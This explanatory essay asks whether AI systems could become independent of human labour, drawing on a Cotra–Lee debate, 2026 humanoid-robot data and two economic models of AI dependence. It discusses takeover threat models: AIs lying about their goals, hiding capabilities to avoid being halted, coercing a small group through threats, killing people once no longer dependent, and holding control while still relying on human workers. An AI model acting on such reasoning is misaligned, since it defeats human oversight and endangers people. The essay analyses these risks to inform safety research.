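AI Impacts argues that an AI might work out how to make chips by itself, but would be risking its future on untested skills. Testing them first would warn people, because an AI running its own chip plant is much easier to notice than one lying about its goals. A reader objected under the post that it doesn't consider the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial fixes. The table partly supports this objection, since an AI that got through the first few months with its power supply intact would have years to solve the remaining problems. Killing everyone today would therefore be extremely risky for an AI, but would not certainly destroy it. The risk would also deter only an AI that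 cared about the future.

### Hands, repairs and numbers

In a 2026 debate with Lee in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra said that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he saw a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra mostly blames their software, as she does for the slow arrival of self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would quickly make existing robot bodies useful. Lee blames the bodies. He points out that a human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. A human body also works for decades and heals its own cuts, and nobody would want a robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor.

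Lee's caution comes from reporting on machines that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches at a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. They needed no breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. A factory robot that does 1,000 operations a day fails ten times a day at 99% reliability, and once every ten days at 99.99%.

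Even after somebody builds a robot with all the abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. Cotra asked whether they should extrapolate if production were doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably as production grows, but did not agree that robots become easier to repair as predictably.

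### What only the workers know

Lee also doubts that the AIs would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, or unwritten skill, such as knowing which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. AI Impacts likewise notes that other organisations have found this expertise hard to copy.

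Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AIs on this work, because automating it is profitable. Alternatively, she said, the AIs might be such good general learners that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wondered how profitable it would be to run a chip plant without workers. If the plant ran no faster, the owner would save only their wages. Cotra answered that the larger gain would come from building more plants, since TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, can't expand fast enough to meet demand. Lee accepted that, but suspected that new plants are slow to build because they depend on knowledge that is hard to write down.

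His thought experiment is strongest against AIs that had never worked in the plants, since AIs that had run most of the machines for years would have their own records of what goes wrong. Time also matters, because if the AIs took twenty years to restart a plant, fewer than 4% of the chips in the example above would still be working.

Chip plants also depend on thousands of suppliers, many in trades where nobody has much reason to build a specialized robot. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work in these trades. She compares them to language models, which learned to write code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time because their training covered all three.

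### Routes without humanoids

Companies may not want humanoid robots in their factories. Lee points out that a simpler machine bolted to the floor is usually cheaper and tougher, and needs a person only to bring it a box of parts. Companies could therefore automate 95% to 99% of a job and keep hiring people for the rest. For this reason, Lee treats humanoids as the main indicator to watch. If robotics advances quickly but few humanoids appear, he would take that as a sign that people still have a role that AIs can't easily fill.

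Cotra's other route would not need factories like today's. Superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might need technology that takes decades to develop. He says aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, yet nobody is close to building a bird that can land on a branch. Robot statistics have almost no bearing on this route, so a long stagnation in robotics would not by itself refute Cotra's forecast.

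### Robots in late 2026

Both agreed that the things to watch are the number of humanoid robots, their abilities, their cost and how easy they are to repair. Lee said a rapid rise in their number, even if the robots weren't very good, would be a sign that he was wrong.

The number of humanoid robots is rising rapidly, though nobody has a reliable count. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports an industry body's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone in the first half of 2026. An earlier report gave 14,400 for all of 2025, but neither disclosed how it counted. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a figure little more than half as large for the first half of 2026. The Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT (2026) says it took about a year to go from its 1,000th humanoid to its 5,000th, and another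 three months to reach its 10,000th.

If the world made 80,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled production every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2036, about when Cotra expects self-sufficiency. Starting from 44,000 would delay this by only a year, so the disagreement about the count hardly matters. How long each robot lasts matters more. A fleet of 100 million needs 10 million replacements a year if robots last ten years, and 100 million a year if they last only one.

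Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the average cost of humanoids from Unitree, another Chinese maker, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025. The article also offers some support for Cotra's view that software was the main obstacle. It describes how Astra, an OpenAI language model not designed for robots, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm.

But most of these robots don't do ordinary work. According to the same article, more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting data. Robots learn acrobatics quickly in simulation but fall over at a kerb that the simulation didn't include. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, says the industry has shown that it can build robots at scale and now has to prove that they can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify doing so.

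The evidence on hands supports Lee. The best robot hands now match human dexterity, but Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, finds that none comes close to combining flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability as human hands do. Some makers have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip, but the sensors can't stand heavy use.

*人形机器人的寿命短板* (彭, 2026), a Chinese report on how long robot parts last, describes a company whose robot hands broke after lifting five kilograms about 50 times. The maker said this was not typical and that its hands had survived up to a million cycles under load. According to an engineer at a warehouse-robot company, hands from the leading makers last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps and a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 a day, so a hand lasts one to two months. Two-fingered grippers last much longer but can't handle as many kinds of object.

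City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* gives figures from a factory that makes bearings for car wheels. Over a year, about a dozen humanoids ran for about 1,000 hours and handled more than 60,000 parts. They took 35 to 40 seconds per part, compared with 15 for a skilled worker. At that speed, one worker could have handled 60,000 parts in about six weeks. The robots succeeded more than 98% of the time. At exactly 98%, a robot would fail about once every half hour, and a person might have to step in. According to the same report, humanoids are at least eight years from doing harder jobs in car making, such as wiring and welding. AGIBOT claims a success rate above 99% and cycles as short as 13 seconds at another car-parts supplier.

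Conventional automation is growing more slowly from a much larger base. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* says that the number of industrial robots in use rose by 9% in 2025, a rate that would double the total in about eight years. ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026) reports the federation's forecast that yearly installations will grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, far short of doubling every year.

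Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) reports that Samsung aims to automate its factories fully or almost fully by 2030. At Hyundai's showcase plant in Singapore, robots already do about half of all tasks. The article adds that most humanoid robots in factories are still being tested.

So far, Cotra has been right about numbers and prices, and Lee about durability. Neither forecast has had a real test, because nearly all this evidence comes from warehouses and assembly lines, while self-sufficiency also requires mines, power stations and chip plants. A better test may come soon. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics lab Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that a robot able to assemble copies of itself was less than two years away. People or other machines would still have to make the parts.

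### Workers with earpieces

AI could reach a weaker milestone well before full self-sufficiency if people did the physical work using the AIs' knowledge. Cotra's example was an AI population kept going by a thousand unskilled people, whom the AIs directed through cameras and earpieces. Workers in a chip plant wouldn't need years of experience, because the AIs would show them which valve to turn.

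Lee thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. He put the number of workers at tens of millions because the leftover jobs are scattered. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, crawl under a floor to connect another, or fix a machine at a particular mine in Chile. Robots might do 99% of the work at the mine, but a person would still have to be there to do the last 1%.

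Keeping one person on duty at a site at all hours takes about four people working 40-hour weeks. A million such sites would need about four million workers, and ten million would need about 40 million, even if each worker had only a few minutes' work a day.

However, Lee was counting the jobs in a modern economy, and AIs wouldn't need most of what it makes. They could close the clothing factories and schools, move workers between sites in self-driving vehicles, and let less urgent repairs wait. But the workers would need food, housing and medicine, which would require more workers. Lee said he wasn't sure how many workers AIs would need, and that it might be millions or hundreds of millions.

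Cotra explained that she had meant thousands of people alongside millions of robots. She guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how that number shrinks. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI could perhaps get the help it needed by threatening or recruiting a small group.

### Who repairs the AIs?

Two papers from November 2026 ask how far AIs would treat people well because they need them. The first is by Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, who treat AIs as a population under natural selection. Their AIs don't plan anything. Those that multiply faster simply become more common. The model works like this:

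1. AIs belong to lineages, which are families that share weights and infrastructure. Each copy either spends a fraction c of its resources on helping people or spends everything on multiplying.
2. In each round of training and deployment, there is a probability p of a shock that hits every copy at once, such as a software fault or a power failure.
3. After a shock, people restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The lineage may also be able to restore some copies itself.
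4. The lineage with the highest long-run growth takes over.

Helping people slows a lineage down in normal times, but it works as insurance. If people restored only helpful copies, a lineage with no helpful copies and no means of repairing itself would die out in the first shock. Let R be the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. When people's only reward for help is restoration, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

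p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)R/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is subtracted because people sometimes restore the wrong copies, and the third because the lineage can repair itself. The table assumes a 2% chance of a shock and a 10% cost of helping.

| People restore the right copies | Self-restoration, R | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
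| Always | 0 | 20% |
| Always | 0.10 | 10% |
| Always | 0.21 | 0% |
| 90% of the time | 0 | 8% |
| 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0% |

In this example, once the AIs could restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can restore them, they would no longer gain by helping people, even though they would still rely on people for most repairs.

Lo and Zhao then let the human population change, assuming that helpful AIs make it grow, unhelpful ones make it shrink, and both effects get stronger as AIs become more numerous relative to people. If AIs can't restore themselves at all, the human population can't dwindle away for good. As it falls, fewer people are left to repair the AIs, shocks cut the AI population back, and the harm eases. If AIs can restore themselves well enough to outgrow people unaided, the human decline no longer limits the AI population in this way. Then either the AIs become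 helpful enough in time and both populations grow, or people decline towards zero. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when shocks happened, people came out ahead within ten generations in 52%. More early shocks helped people by holding the AIs back while the human population grew.

The protective result depends on two assumptions, that the AIs can't restore themselves and that human help falls to zero as the human population does. It is also weaker than it sounds, because the model treats population as a continuous quantity that can fall to a hundredth of a person and still recover, which is impossible for a real population. The gloomy result depends on unhelpful AIs harming people more as those AIs multiply, which Lo and Zhao assume and don't derive from any account of the economy. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The model also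 doesn't cover an AI that kills everyone in a week, because everything in it happens gradually over generations.

### What people could still bargain for

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats AI as a single party that does have aims and bargains with people over a fixed stock of resources. Suppose it cares nothing for people. If it leaves them a share x, enough to keep them working, it can use the remaining 1 − x at full productivity. If it takes everything and does without people, it produces only a fraction θ of what it could have produced with their help. It is therefore better off with people only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so the most it will give them is just under

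1 − θ.

Let x_h be the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI. They can get it only if x_h is less than 1 − θ. Suppose they need 10%. An AI that could produce 60% as much without them would give up to 40%, so a deal is possible. An AI that could produce 95% as much without them would give at most 5%, and one that could produce just as much would give nothing. The AI's capability cancels out of the calculation, so a system a thousand times as productive would offer the same share if it depended on people to the same degree.

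Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it pays them only enough to keep them working or what they could get by refusing, whichever is more.

People would have more leverage if they could damage the AI. If they could destroy a fraction γ of its potential output, the most it would give them would rise to 1 − θ + γ, which is 13% when θ is 95% and γ is 8%. But if the AI's output grew a hundredfold and the amount they could destroy stayed the same, γ would fall to 0.08% and the limit would return to about 5%.

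Bargaining power also depends on how many groups can supply what the AI needs. If several identical groups can, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. The AI might depend on tens of millions of workers with earpieces and still give them very little, because anyone who can follow instructions can replace any of them. They would have to act together to have much leverage. A small group that controlled the only source of advanced chips would be in a far better position to bargain, at least for its own members.

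Mohseni's conclusion that this leverage disappears depends mainly on two unproven assumptions, that AIs become more independent as they become more capable and that people's power to damage them shrinks relative to what they produce. If AIs always needed enough of something that only people could supply, the good deals could last. The conclusion also requires that people and AIs want the same resources. Mohseni accepts that an AI that could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people would leave them no worse off. But he points out that an AI could harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. His separate claim, that an AI would have to care about people almost perfectly to keep them as well off as before, also assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable.

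The two models differ on how long dependence protects people. In Lo and Zhao's example, the incentive to help disappears while people still do most of the repairs. In the bargaining example, the two sides can still reach a good deal until the AI is 90% independent. The models measure different things and use invented numbers, so the gap between them means little. Still, both suggest that the protection could end well before AI is fully self-sufficient.

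### What dependence does and does not prevent

An AI that needs people has a reason to preserve them, which could give them time. Mohseni recommends that people also track how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still depends on human work. This may be easier to judge than an AI's abilities or intentions, because a chip plant with no staff is harder to hide. He shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, then capable AIs have a reason to hide what they can do, whether or not they mean harm.

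Even if people see AIs becoming independent of human workers, they may not stop it. The AIs may not need a secret plan, because companies could openly replace the workers to save money. Cotra expects AI companies to automate their own supply chain within a couple of years of being able to.

An AI's dependence on people also can't stop it from killing them if it wrongly believes it no longer needs them, and its own later failure would not bring them back. Dependence does little to prevent misuse either, because a weapon that someone designs with an AI does the same harm whether or not the AI needs people.

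Depending on human labour would not stop AIs from being in charge. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take and keep firm control of the world while relying on people for important physical work. Rulers have usually depended on the labour of the people they ruled, and this has often given those people very little say.
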